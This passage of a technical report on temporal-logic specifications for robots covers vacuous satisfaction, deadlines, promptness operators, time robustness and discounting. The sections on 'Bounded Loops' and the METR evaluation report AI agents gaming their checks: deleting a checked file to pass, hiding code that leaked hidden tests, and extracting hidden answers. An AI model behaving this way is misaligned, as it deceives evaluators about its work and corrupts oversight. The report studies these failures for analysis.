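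Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, illustrates it with the same form of rule, "always, if p holds, then eventually q holds". Beatty and Bryant called the problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design.

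Even a rule that sets a time limit on the response can be satisfied by a run in which the trigger never occurs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a rule that any request in the first 5 time units must get an acknowledgement within 10. A run with no requests satisfies it. To catch such runs, the paper writes a second formula for each trigger, stating that the trigger never occurs, and flags every run that satisfies this formula. For the robot, the second formula would be G ¬low_battery.

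Someone then has to judge whether the flag matters, because a robot that recharges early also never has a low battery. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem and that some detection methods are slow, so a user may wait a long time for an unimportant warning.

A check that can pass vacuously is more dangerous when the system under test can remove what the check examines. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a job. Some passed if the file they were supposed to inspect was missing, so an agent could delete the file and finish on its first attempt. Another check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to a list of known law reports, so it never examined an invented case cited to a report that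 wasn't on the list.

Bhardwaj and his co-authors found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue, all in code that had already passed review and shipped. After they repaired the checks, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results. When they damaged results in new ways, the repaired checks accepted 23.3% of them. The figures come from a preprint and cover only this catalogue, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere.

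### Winning by making the assumption false

A robot often has to rely on how its environment behaves, so engineers give its planner a specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the robot must achieve these goals". The robot can satisfy this by achieving the goals or by stopping the environment from meeting the assumptions.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this with two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows at both ends, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The planner controls one robot, which has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. The other could block the middle forever, so the engineers assume that it keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells. The specification is

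(GF other_lower_left ∧ GF other_upper_right) ⇒ (GF upper_left ∧ GF lower_right).

A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass and then cross, but the synthesis tool slugs produced one that blocks the other robot. As soon as the other robot has moved up, the controlled robot drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The other robot can never return to that cell, so the assumption is false and the whole formula is true, although neither robot does its job. If the other robot delays at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle column and blocks it there instead.

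Majumdar and colleagues say that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers. To fix this, they add a requirement called non-conflictingness, which says that after any finite sequence of moves, the other robot must still have some way to meet its assumption. This resembles Lamport's condition that a system should never reach a point where it can no longer meet its own requirements, except that here the robot must not put the other robot in that position.

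No LTL formula can express the new requirement, because it depends on which other runs remain possible. Suppose the other robot never returns to its corner. This is acceptable if it was always free to return, but not if the controlled robot blocked it, and the trace can be identical in both cases. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the synthesis algorithm. Their version handles a restricted class of LTL formulas called GR(1), and its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as that of the usual algorithm for this class.

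The repair assumes that the neighbour will do its part if the robot lets it. If the neighbour is broken, the specification requires nothing of the robot. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible rather than because they describe the real surroundings.

### An AI agent that passed the tests

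Recent AI agents provide a well-documented example outside formal logic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

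METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
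| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, but the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours gives an idea of how far passing the tests can be from doing the task. If a score records only whether the tests pass, a stolen answer scores the same as an honest solution and higher than an honest attempt that fails. The standard method corrects this only for the cheating that METR detects.

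METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges that the model sometimes cheats.

### Reading the specification as evidence

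Each of these systems treated its specification as a complete statement of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The designer chose that reward with certain test situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about others.

A designer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward gives an arbitrary value. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on every test map, so the robot can't infer which of the two rewards Alice intended.

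To calculate with this idea, they assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in testing:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average intended reward earned in the tests by the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β measures how well the designer chooses the written reward, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

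We can try the calculation on the charger example, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with rewards, not formulas. Suppose an owner tests two instructions. Under F charger, the robot happens to drive straight there, and under "tour the house, then charge", it tours first. The owner keeps F charger. Assume that the three possible wishes below are equally likely at the start and that β = 3.

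| What the owner wants | Value of driving straight | Value of touring first | Probability of choosing F charger | Probability of the wish afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive soon | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Arrive at any time | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tour first | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The formula literally means "arrive at any time", but the owner is now nearly twice as likely to want the robot to "arrive soon", because an owner who didn't care about time could just as well have picked the other instruction. Averaged over the three wishes, driving straight has a value of 0.97 and touring first has a value of 0.36, so the robot drives straight.

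The conclusion depends on the robot knowing what happened in the tests. If the instruction F charger had produced the tour, and the owner had chosen it over an instruction that produced the direct drive, the same calculation would favour touring.

The robot's behaviour also depends on how it uses the probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the plan with the best worst case across a sample of possible intentions. In simulation it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally, though it did less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had never seen lava. For the charger, worst-case planning would fail if the sample included all three wishes, because each behaviour is worth 0 under one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar limitation, that a cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar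 lava.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by asking the designer to compare reward functions, picking the comparisons that will reveal most about the intended one. It did substantially better than the original method in test environments. An owner could easily answer a question about time, provided the list of possible intentions included some that depend on time.

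### A contract without a date

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties may not think of every case, or may find it too expensive to write them all down. They may also expect to renegotiate later or have a court fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that mistakes in reward functions are equally routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons.

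Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in their path even if the contract only sets a price per box. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms, which law and custom add to the written contract. The worker knows that if she broke the vase, other people would hold her responsible, and she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

Contract law also implies a term about time. Section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for commercial dealings that American states have adopted, covers sales contracts with no agreed time for delivery or another action. New York's version provides that the time "shall be a reasonable time" (New York State Senate, 2014, *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination*). Article 33 of the United Nations convention on international sales similarly requires a seller to deliver on the agreed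 date or within the agreed period, and otherwise "within a reasonable time after the conclusion of the contract" (CISG-online, *Art. 33 CISG*). A seller who promised delivery without naming a date could not normally defend a pointless delay of 116 days by saying that the goods arrived eventually.

A machine can follow such a rule only if something determines what is reasonable. A fixed multiple of the shortest route is easy to compute, but in the two-route house, a limit of twice the shortest route is 20 moves, which rules out the safe trip through the kitchen. Records of earlier trips would help in a familiar house but not in a new one. A planner also has to choose its route beforehand, whereas a court can decide what was reasonable after learning what went wrong.

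Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need the robot to predict which actions the surrounding community would judge wrong, and to penalize those actions when it plans. They doubt that anyone could program in the norms directly, because what counts as wrong depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. They propose this as a research programme and do not test it in the paper.

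Contract theory also gives a reason not to reward speed too strongly. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, showed that paying generously for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores. Similarly, a strong reward for arriving early could draw effort away from taking care around vases, which is harder to measure than arrival time.

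A language model that translates instructions into formulas could supply a default time limit, since people often write about how long household errands take. But the added limit would count as a mistake under the usual tests of translation.

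## Does a deadline close the gap?

A deadline turns endless wandering into a failure that an observer can detect, but the robot may still waste any spare time the deadline allows. In the two-route house, one particular limit leaves no spare time, but that limit stops working as soon as the map, the starting point or the reliability of the robot's moves changes.

The bounded "eventually", F≤k p, requires p to hold within k steps:

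σ, i ⊨ F≤k p if and only if σ, j ⊨ p for some step j with i ≤ j ≤ i + k.

This operator lets nobody write anything new in LTL. As Kupferman and colleagues point out, it abbreviates nested uses of X ("next"). With ∨ for "or", F≤3 charger is short for

charger ∨ X(charger ∨ X(charger ∨ X charger)).

### Lateness becomes visible

A trace violates F≤k charger when charger is false at every step from 0 to k, and nothing the robot does later can change that. Every violation can therefore be detected from a finite part of the run, which makes F≤k charger a safety property, like "never go onto the stairs". If the robot has not arrived by step 40, a monitor for F≤40 charger reports "false" at that step, while a monitor for F charger ("eventually reach the charger") would still report "inconclusive" after a year without arrival.

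In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) describes this shift for real-time systems. He writes that a promise that something good will happen within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety", and he attributes this to time advancing on its own. We can tell that a robot missed a deadline only if time reaches that deadline. In a model with real-valued timestamps, a trace could have entries at 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 … seconds and never reach a deadline of one second. If the trace instead has one entry per move, it always reaches step k.

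Repeated visits work the same way. G F≤k charger requires the robot to be at the charger within k more moves from every step. The robot that doubles the gap between its visits satisfies GF charger, but it violates the bounded formula for every k because its gaps eventually exceed any k.

### Three ranges of k

In the two-route house (10 moves past the staircase with a 1% risk of a fall, or 40 safe moves through the kitchen), a planner that maximises the probability of satisfying F≤k charger behaves as follows:

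| Limit k | Route | Probability of arriving in time | Moves the robot may waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | None is fast enough | 0 | |
| 10 to 39 | Past the staircase | 0.99 | k − 10 |
| 40 or more | Through the kitchen | 1 | k − 40 |

When k is below 10, every policy has probability 0 of meeting the deadline, so every policy is optimal, including standing still. When k is 39, the planner has to send the robot by the stairs. When k is 40, it sends the robot through the kitchen instead, and when k is 100, the robot can roam the safe rooms for 60 moves before taking the kitchen route.

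The deadline fixes one fault of plain F charger. If the kitchen route took 40,000 moves, a planner with no deadline would still choose it to avoid the 1% risk, but a planner with k = 100 would take the stairs. The deadline makes some delays unacceptable, but it also makes all arrivals up to step 100 equally good and arrival at step 101 as bad as never arriving.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, object to this second feature of deadlines. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an event that comes a moment late from one that comes very late or never, because all three violate the requirement. This matters when a robot has a setback. Suppose k = 40 and a closed door delays the robot, so that at step 35 it still has 10 moves to go. Every continuation now violates the formula, so a planner that uses only the formula ranks finishing the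 trip no higher than stopping.

Adding F charger as a second requirement doesn't help. Any trace that satisfies F≤40 charger also satisfies F charger, so the conjunction is equivalent to F≤40 charger. The designer has to rank the two requirements instead, so that the planner first maximises the probability of arriving on time and then, among the policies that tie, the probability of arriving at all.

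### Choosing the number

With k = 40, the only policy that succeeds with probability 1 drives through the kitchen without a wasted move. This limit closes the gap completely for an owner who wants the safe route.

When a planner solves the value equation round by round, round n gives the highest probability of arriving within n moves. A single computation of 40 rounds therefore fills in the whole table with little extra work, and the owner can see where the probability rises before picking a limit.

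But a fixed deadline fits only one starting point. The formula G(low_battery ⇒ F≤40 charger) sets the same limit wherever the battery runs low. If that happens two moves from the charger, the robot can waste 38 moves and still meet the deadline. A two-move limit would prevent that, but the robot couldn't meet it from the living room.

A limit with no slack is also brittle. For example, a loose rug in the kitchen might make each move there fail with probability 0.01, leaving the robot where it was. A robot that keeps to the kitchen then arrives within 40 moves with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.669, because a single slip makes it late. With k = 41 it can slip once and still arrive on time, so the probability is 0.937, and with k = 42 it is 0.991. Turning back to the stairs after an early slip raises the probabilities for k = 40 and k = 41 somewhat, but not to 0.99. The planner therefore sends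 the robot through the kitchen when k is 42 but past the staircase when k is 40 or 41, so someone who chose 40 to get the safe route would get the risky one.

When chance decides how long a task takes, there may be no finite deadline that the robot is certain to meet. The robot pushing at the sticky flap eventually gets through with probability 1, but the probability that it gets through within k pushes is below 1 for every k. A deadline does at least distinguish a good flap from a bad one. To get through with probability 0.99, the robot needs 7 pushes if each push has a 1 in 2 chance of opening the flap, and 4,603 if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

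### What counts as a step

F≤k counts entries in the trace, and the modeller decides what makes an entry. On the map with one state per room, the kitchen route takes two steps and the staircase route, which is faster, takes three. An owner who writes F≤2 charger to hurry the robot therefore rules out the faster route and allows the slower one. If the trace gains an entry only when the robot changes rooms, an hour in the living room adds no steps.

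Finer steps make the count more accurate, but they give the planner a larger product to search. The automaton for F≤k charger has to count the entries that have gone by, so it needs k + 1 "waiting" states and one "done" state, whereas F charger needs one of each. With the 50 cells of the gated house and k = 40, the product has 50 × 42 = 2,100 pairs of cell and automaton state, compared with 100 for the plain formula. If the modeller divides each move into ten steps, the map grows to about 500 states and k to 400, and the product has about 200,000 pairs. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to the Vehicle Routing Problem*, Vasile and Belta split journeys into pieces of one time unit in this way when several drones have to fly at once without colliding.

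The deadline also makes the formula depend on the robot's hardware, which F charger does not. Under F≤40 charger, new motors that cover two cells per step instead of one double the distance the robot can wander before it has to return to the charger.

### Logics that measure time

Several logics put the time limit into the language, and they differ in what they can express about the charger:

| Logic | What it adds | Example |
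|---|---|---|
| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | Time intervals on the operators | F[0,120] charger: at the charger within 120 seconds |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Time intervals, and conditions on continuous quantities | F[0,120] (distance ≤ 0.5): within half a metre of it within 120 seconds |
| Mission-time LTL | A finite range of whole steps on every temporal operator | F[0,40] charger: at the charger within 40 steps |
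| Time-window temporal logic (TWTL) | Operators for "hold" and "within" | [H² charger]^[0,40]: at the charger for 2 time units within the first 40 |

Mission-time LTL has no unlimited "eventually", so every formula gets a definite verdict by a step that can be calculated in advance. STL suits a robot whose position varies continuously, but Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis for STL are generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. They describe MTL as a compromise, because planners can still work with finite graphs. MTL also has hard cases, but Ouaknine and Worrell show in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that an algorithm can always decide whether some timed trace satisfies a formula in a fragment that includes "never" rules and responses with a time limit.

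Vasile and Belta designed TWTL for drones that have to service sites for set periods within set windows. The whole service period has to fit inside the window, so in the last row of the table the robot must dock by step 38. The 40-move kitchen route arrives two steps too late, although it would satisfy F≤40 charger.

They argue that translating such tasks into older logics invites mistakes, and their own comparison contains one. The task is to service site A for 4 time units within the window from 3 to 8. Their bounded LTL version, as printed, begins F≤4 G≤4 A, which omits the window's start time. A drone that services A from step 0 to step 4 and then leaves satisfies this formula, even though it is away for most of the window.

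Even with timestamps, whether a robot satisfies a timed goal can depend on how the log is interpreted. Suppose a log records that the robot is in the living room at 0 seconds, docks at its charger at 90 and leaves for the hall at 600. The formula F[100,200] charger means that the robot is at the charger at some time between 100 and 200 seconds. It is true if the log represents a continuous history, since the robot stays docked from 90 to 600. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) uses an interpretation in which only recorded events count. The formula is then false because no event falls between 100 and 200 seconds.

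### A limit that nobody has named

Kupferman and colleagues' prompt-LTL is a logic for designers who want "eventually" to have a limit but can't specify what it is. It adds one operator, "prompt eventually" (F_prompt). A system satisfies a formula with this operator if there is a single number k such that replacing each F_prompt with F≤k gives a formula that every run of the system satisfies.

Plain F allows each run to have its own waiting time, but F_prompt requires a single k, chosen before the run, that bounds every wait in every run.

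A goal can be "prompt" under this definition and still take a very long time to reach. A robot that always takes ten million moves to reach the charger satisfies F_prompt charger with k = 10,000,000. Kupferman and colleagues also show that a short formula can require a very large k. For any n, they describe a formula of length proportional to n whose smallest possible k is exponential in n, because the system must count up to 2ⁿ − 1 with n binary digits to satisfy it.

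To check such formulas without searching for k, they colour the steps of a run green and red in alternating blocks. In place of "p holds within k steps", they require p to hold within the current block, the next block or the step right after it:

(green ⇒ green U (red U p)) ∧ (red ⇒ red U (green U p)).

Suppose a robot is never more than 40 moves from its next charger visit, and colour its run in alternating green and red blocks of 40 moves. From step 10, in a green block, it reaches the charger by step 50, in the next red block, so the coloured formula holds. Conversely, if the coloured formula holds and no block is longer than 40 moves, the robot never waits more than 80 moves. The colours replace the unknown number, but the guaranteed bound doubles.

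The coloured formula is ordinary LTL, and by itself it only requires each block to end. A planner can still use it, because the controllers it builds have finitely many states. If a controller with n states produced a block longer than n + 1 steps, some state would occur twice in it, and the environment could make the controller repeat that loop forever without a change of colour. That would violate the formula, so every block has at most n + 1 steps and every wait at most 2n + 2. To check an existing system, the algorithm looks for a run that violates the coloured formula and has a repeated state in every block. Repeating the loops between those states can make the blocks arbitrarily long, so no bound k holds for the system.

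The unknown limit adds little to the computation required. Checking a system against a prompt-LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Building a controller is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Both results are the same as for plain LTL. *Prompt Delay* (Klein and Zimmermann, 2016) studies controllers that may wait for some of the environment's later inputs before they respond. Allowing this delay makes the construction triply exponential for both logics.

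### When promptness adds something

For the single instruction "return to the charger", F_prompt adds nothing if every run of a finite system satisfies F charger. If the system has N states, then N already serves as the limit, because a run that took more than N moves would repeat a state before reaching the charger, and some run could then repeat those states forever and never arrive. Chatterjee and Henzinger likewise note in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* that bounded and unbounded versions coincide for goals that a system has to reach only once.

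The random walker in the corridor, which arrives only with probability 1, has no such limit.

"Come to the charger and stay" is different, because a system can satisfy it without meeting any fixed deadline. Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state system that can describe a robot that starts on its charger. The owner may lift it off once, at any step, to clean it for one step, and after that it stays docked for good. If she never lifts it, it never leaves. Every run therefore satisfies FG charger ("from some step on, always at the charger"). But the owner may wait a million steps before cleaning the robot, and its permanent stay begins only after the cleaning. No single k bounds the wait for that stay in all runs, so the system violates F_prompt G charger.

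They also write that promptness doesn't matter within a single run, because a run that meets an "eventually" does so after some definite wait. This is true of F charger but not of repeated goals, since the robot with doubling gaps satisfies GF charger in a single run while its waits grow without limit. That robot needs unlimited memory, so their claim still holds for a finite system that has only one run.

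Chatterjee and Henzinger consider an opponent who causes the growing delays. Their motivating example is a lift that takes longer to respond to each call, which satisfies "a lift eventually arrives" but would be unacceptable in practice. Their technical example resembles a robot that must keep returning to its charger through a flap, which a child may hold shut. The specification excuses the robot if the child holds the flap shut for ever. If the child instead holds it for one move on the first trip, two on the second, three on the third and so on, always letting go, the robot meets its specification but can't keep its waits within any fixed limit. Chatterjee and Henzinger show that without the excuse, if a robot on a finite map can guarantee to keep returning, it can also guarantee to do so within some fixed number of moves each time.

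In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger apply the idea to processes that share a processor. The standard condition is that no process waits for ever once it can act. They consider this weaker than it needs to be, and require that each run have some unknown k, which may differ between runs, such that no process waits more than k turns in a row. A robot with a dial for the number of moves between charger visits, and no highest setting, would meet a condition of this kind. However, it would fail G F_prompt charger, which needs one limit for all the settings.

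### Credit for arriving early

All these formulas treat all arrivals before the deadline as equally good. So does spatial robustness, the usual score in STL, because it takes the maximum over the window. A robot that parks on the charger after 10 seconds of a 60-second window scores the same as one that parks there after 59.

Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with three signals that must be positive at some time in a window. One is positive for most of the window, another has a short spike, and a third becomes positive just before the window closes. All three have the same maximum and therefore the same score, although a slight delay would make the third fail.

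Their remedy, time robustness, measures the margin in time. The left time robustness of p at a given moment is how long p has been continuously true or, if p is false, minus how long it has been continuously false. The score for "eventually" is the highest of these values in its window. If that score is positive, delaying events by less than the score can't make the formula false. For a robot that docks at time a and stays, the score for F[0,60] charger is 60 − a. At one move per time unit, the staircase route scores 50 and the kitchen route 20, so maximising the score favours docking early.

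The measure can understate how much delay is acceptable. A robot that docks at time 10 and leaves for good at time 12 scores only 2, although it could have come 49 units later and still met the deadline. Silvetti and colleagues' version for event logs avoids this by scoring F[0,60] charger as the time between the earliest charger event and the deadline, so this robot gets 50. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) extends the idea from measuring behaviour to designing controllers.

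A larger margin still doesn't necessarily mean an earlier response. In one of Silvetti and colleagues' examples, a response must come between 10 and 20 time units after a request. Responses after 11, 17 and 15 units can shift by 1, 3 and 5 units respectively without leaving the window, so the one in the middle scores best. If an owner tells the robot to dock between 30 and 60 seconds from now, docking after 45 seconds scores higher than docking after 31.

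Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, reward earliness. Their example is an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. The usual formula accepts an airbag that operates after 1 millisecond and one that operates after 9.99 milliseconds equally. Their "averaged eventually" operator takes the best value reached so far at each moment of the window, counts negative values as 0, and averages the results over the window. If a true proposition is worth 1, an event at time t in a window of length T scores (T − t)/T, so operating after 1 millisecond scores 0.9 and operating after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001.

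The score was designed to help software search for inputs that make a model of a car violate its specification, and it made the search several times faster on some benchmarks. Used as a robot's goal, it can favour a dangerous route. With T = 60, the staircase route scores 50/60 if the robot doesn't fall, and the kitchen route scores 20/60. A planner that maximises the average score would take the stairs unless the risk of falling exceeded 60%. At the actual risk of 1%, it would choose the kitchen only if T were more than 3,010 moves, and with T that large, arriving one move earlier adds less than a thirtieth of a percentage point to the score.

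Akazaki and Hasuo's logic also requires a deadline for "the sooner the better" to have any effect. As the window length T grows, (T − t)/T approaches 1 for every arrival time t, so they define the averaged operator on an endless window to be the ordinary one.

They offer a gentler formula as well:

F[0,T] p ∨ F̄[T,T+δ] p,

where F̄ is the averaged "eventually". It gives full credit up to T and then less and less until T + δ. With T = 40 and δ = 20, a robot that arrives by step 40 scores 1, one that arrives at step 50 scores 0.5, and one that arrives at step 60 scores nothing. A delayed robot now has a reason to keep going. Both routes score 1 if the robot completes them without delay, so the risk of a fall decides between them, and the planner chooses the kitchen. A robot that takes the stairs or starts near the charger can still waste time before step 40 for free.

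### The deadline the battery sets

A robot's battery may set a time limit that nobody has to choose, through the formula ¬empty U charger ("not empty until at the charger"). If the robot in the two-route house starts with enough charge for 60 moves, and standing still uses as much charge as moving, the battery is empty at step 60 and the formula is equivalent to F≤60 charger. The robot can use its last unit of charge to reach the charger and still satisfy the formula.

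This rules out the 116-day tour and every other trip of more than 60 moves. The robot has to leave the living room by step 20 to go through the kitchen and by step 50 to go past the staircase. A planner that maximises the probability of success chooses the kitchen, and the robot may waste up to 20 moves on the way, half the number the trip needs. If it starts with charge for only 35 moves, the kitchen route is too long and it has to go past the staircase.

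If a robot with an empty battery can't move in the model, plain F charger has the same effect, because a robot that stops in the hall never reaches the charger. The deadline then comes from the model. Vasile and Belta handle their drones' batteries this way. Charge falls in proportion to the time away from a charging station, and the planner builds this into the graph it searches, so it never considers a plan that would run a battery below zero. In one of their examples, a full battery lasts 20 time units and takes 60 to recharge.

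The battery's deadline depends on how long the robot can run, which may have little to do with how long the owner wants to wait. A battery that lasts three hours at one move per second allows 10,800 moves, though the kitchen route needs only 40, and a longer-lasting battery would allow even slower routes.

The limit is also only as accurate as the planner's estimate of consumption. If thick carpet makes each move use 1.2 units of charge instead of 1, the 60 units last 50 moves. A robot that leaves at once through the kitchen reaches the charger with enough charge for 10 more moves. A robot that first uses up its 20 spare moves stops 10 moves short of the charger, although its plan satisfied ¬empty U charger in the planner's model.

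## Does discounting close the gap?

Discounting gives the robot a reason to avoid every unnecessary move, whereas a deadline lets it waste time up to the limit. But the discount factor also determines how much danger the robot will accept to save time, and the person who picks the factor may not realise this.

Let F_γ charger be the discounted version of F charger ("eventually reach the charger"). A run that first reaches the charger at step t is worth γᵗ, and a run that never arrives is worth 0. The planner maximises the average worth over all runs.

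In the corridor with cells 0 to 10 and γ = 0.99, driving straight to the charger is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. For the random walker, let vᵢ be the average worth from cell i. Then

v₀ = γv₁
vᵢ = γ(½vᵢ₋₁ + ½vᵢ₊₁) for i = 1, …, 9
v₁₀ = 1.

The solution uses the hyperbolic cosine, cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. If θ is the positive number with cosh θ = 1/γ, then vᵢ = cosh(iθ)/cosh(10θ), because cosh((i − 1)θ) + cosh((i + 1)θ) = 2 cosh θ cosh(iθ). For γ = 0.99, θ is about 0.142, so v₀ = 1/cosh(10θ) ≈ 0.457. The direct robot's value is now about twice the other robot's, whereas both had a value of 1 under plain F charger.

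The walker takes 100 moves on average, but at γ = 0.99 a robot that always took exactly 100 moves would be worth only 0.366. The walker is worth more because a run that arrives early gains more than an equally late run loses. Discounting therefore favors a variable arrival time over a fixed one with the same average. For example, an even chance of arriving after 10 or 190 moves also averages 100 moves but is worth 0.526.

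Discounting also breaks the tie between moving left and moving right. At cell 4, moving right and then driving straight to the charger is worth 0.99⁶ = 0.941, while moving left first is worth 0.99⁸ = 0.923. A policy that always takes an action with the highest value now reaches the charger.

### The price of a move

In the two-route house, the staircase route is worth 0.99γ¹⁰, because the robot falls with probability 0.01, and the kitchen route is worth γ⁴⁰.

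| γ | Past the staircase | Through the kitchen | Planner's choice | Delay that halves the worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.895 | 0.669 | Staircase | 69 moves |
| About 0.99967 | 0.987 | 0.987 | Tie | About 2,070 moves |
| 0.9999 | 0.989 | 0.996 | Kitchen | About 6,930 moves |

All three factors look close to 1, and it is hard to guess from the numbers alone which route each one favours. A general rule makes the choice clearer. Suppose a risky route takes t moves and fails with probability r, while a safe one takes d moves more. The risky route is worth (1 − r)γᵗ and the safe one γᵗ⁺ᵈ, so the planner takes the risk whenever

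r < 1 − γᵈ.

At γ = 0.99, the planner will accept a risk of up to 26% to save 30 moves, but at γ = 0.9999 it will accept only 0.3%. The discount factor determines how much risk the planner will take to save time, although the instruction "return to the charger" doesn't specify anything about time or risk.

An exchange rate between delay and risk is better than none. A planner that only maximises the probability of arrival accepts any delay to avoid any risk. A planner that discounts with γ = 0.9999 refuses a 40,000-move detour, because arriving that late is worth only 0.018, and takes the stairs if the risk there is one in a billion.

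Choosing γ to match how quickly an arrival loses its value for the owner may make the planner take more risk than she wants. Suppose she says an arrival is worth half as much after ten minutes, and the robot makes one move a second. Then γ = 0.99884, and the planner will accept a 3.4% risk of a fall to save half a minute. She may well be that impatient and still not want the robot to take that risk. F_γ charger gives a fall the same value as an endless delay, so γ determines how the planner weighs both delay and the risk of falling. Setting these separately requires a second number, such as a penalty for falling.

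The right factor also depends on how the modeller divides time. If each move is split into ten steps and γ stays at 0.9999, the staircase route is worth 0.980 and the kitchen route 0.961, so the planner switches to the stairs although nothing in the house has changed. To keep the old choice, the modeller has to replace γ with its tenth root, about 0.99999.

### A deadline that expires at random

The discounted worth of a route is also the probability that the robot meets a random deadline. Suppose that after each move, time runs out with probability 1 − c. A robot that arrives at step t is then in time with probability cᵗ, which is the discounted worth when γ = c. With c = 0.99, time runs out after 100 moves on average, and the staircase route's discounted worth of 0.895 is the probability that the robot neither falls nor runs out of time.

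*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) builds a logic from such deadlines, called geometric LTL because the time to expiry follows a geometric distribution. The paper uses μ in one place for the probability that the deadline continues and in another for the probability that it expires, so this report uses c instead.

Planning with a random deadline takes less computation than planning with a fixed one, because the planner does not have to count moves. Three states are enough to track F charger with a random deadline: "waiting", "done" and "expired". The gated house has 50 cells, so there are at most 150 combinations of cell and state, compared with 2,100 for a fixed limit of 40 moves.

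Littman and colleagues wanted instructions that keep their meaning when the environment changes, and they think rewards do this badly. In their example, a robot should reach a goal without ever being in a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The first action takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second has probability 1 − p of taking it to the goal without entering a bad state, and otherwise leaves it in a bad state permanently. The second action is right whenever p is below 1, because the first always breaks the rule.

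A designer could try a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. If p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the robot choose correctly. If p = 0.3, no penalty does, because a robot that gets stuck is penalized again at every step, so raising r lowers the second action's value more than the first's. With the formula ¬bad U goal and a random deadline, only the first bad step counts, so the first action always scores 0 and the second scores more for any p below 1.

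Such formulas still contain the exchange rate, because someone has to choose c. They also become hard to interpret when one temporal operator contains another. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, call the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL unclear.

### Formulas with degrees of truth

Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced discounted LTL in 2014. It gives every formula a value between 0 and 1 on every trace, instead of "true" or "false". In the version that Alur and colleagues use, written here with a single factor γ:

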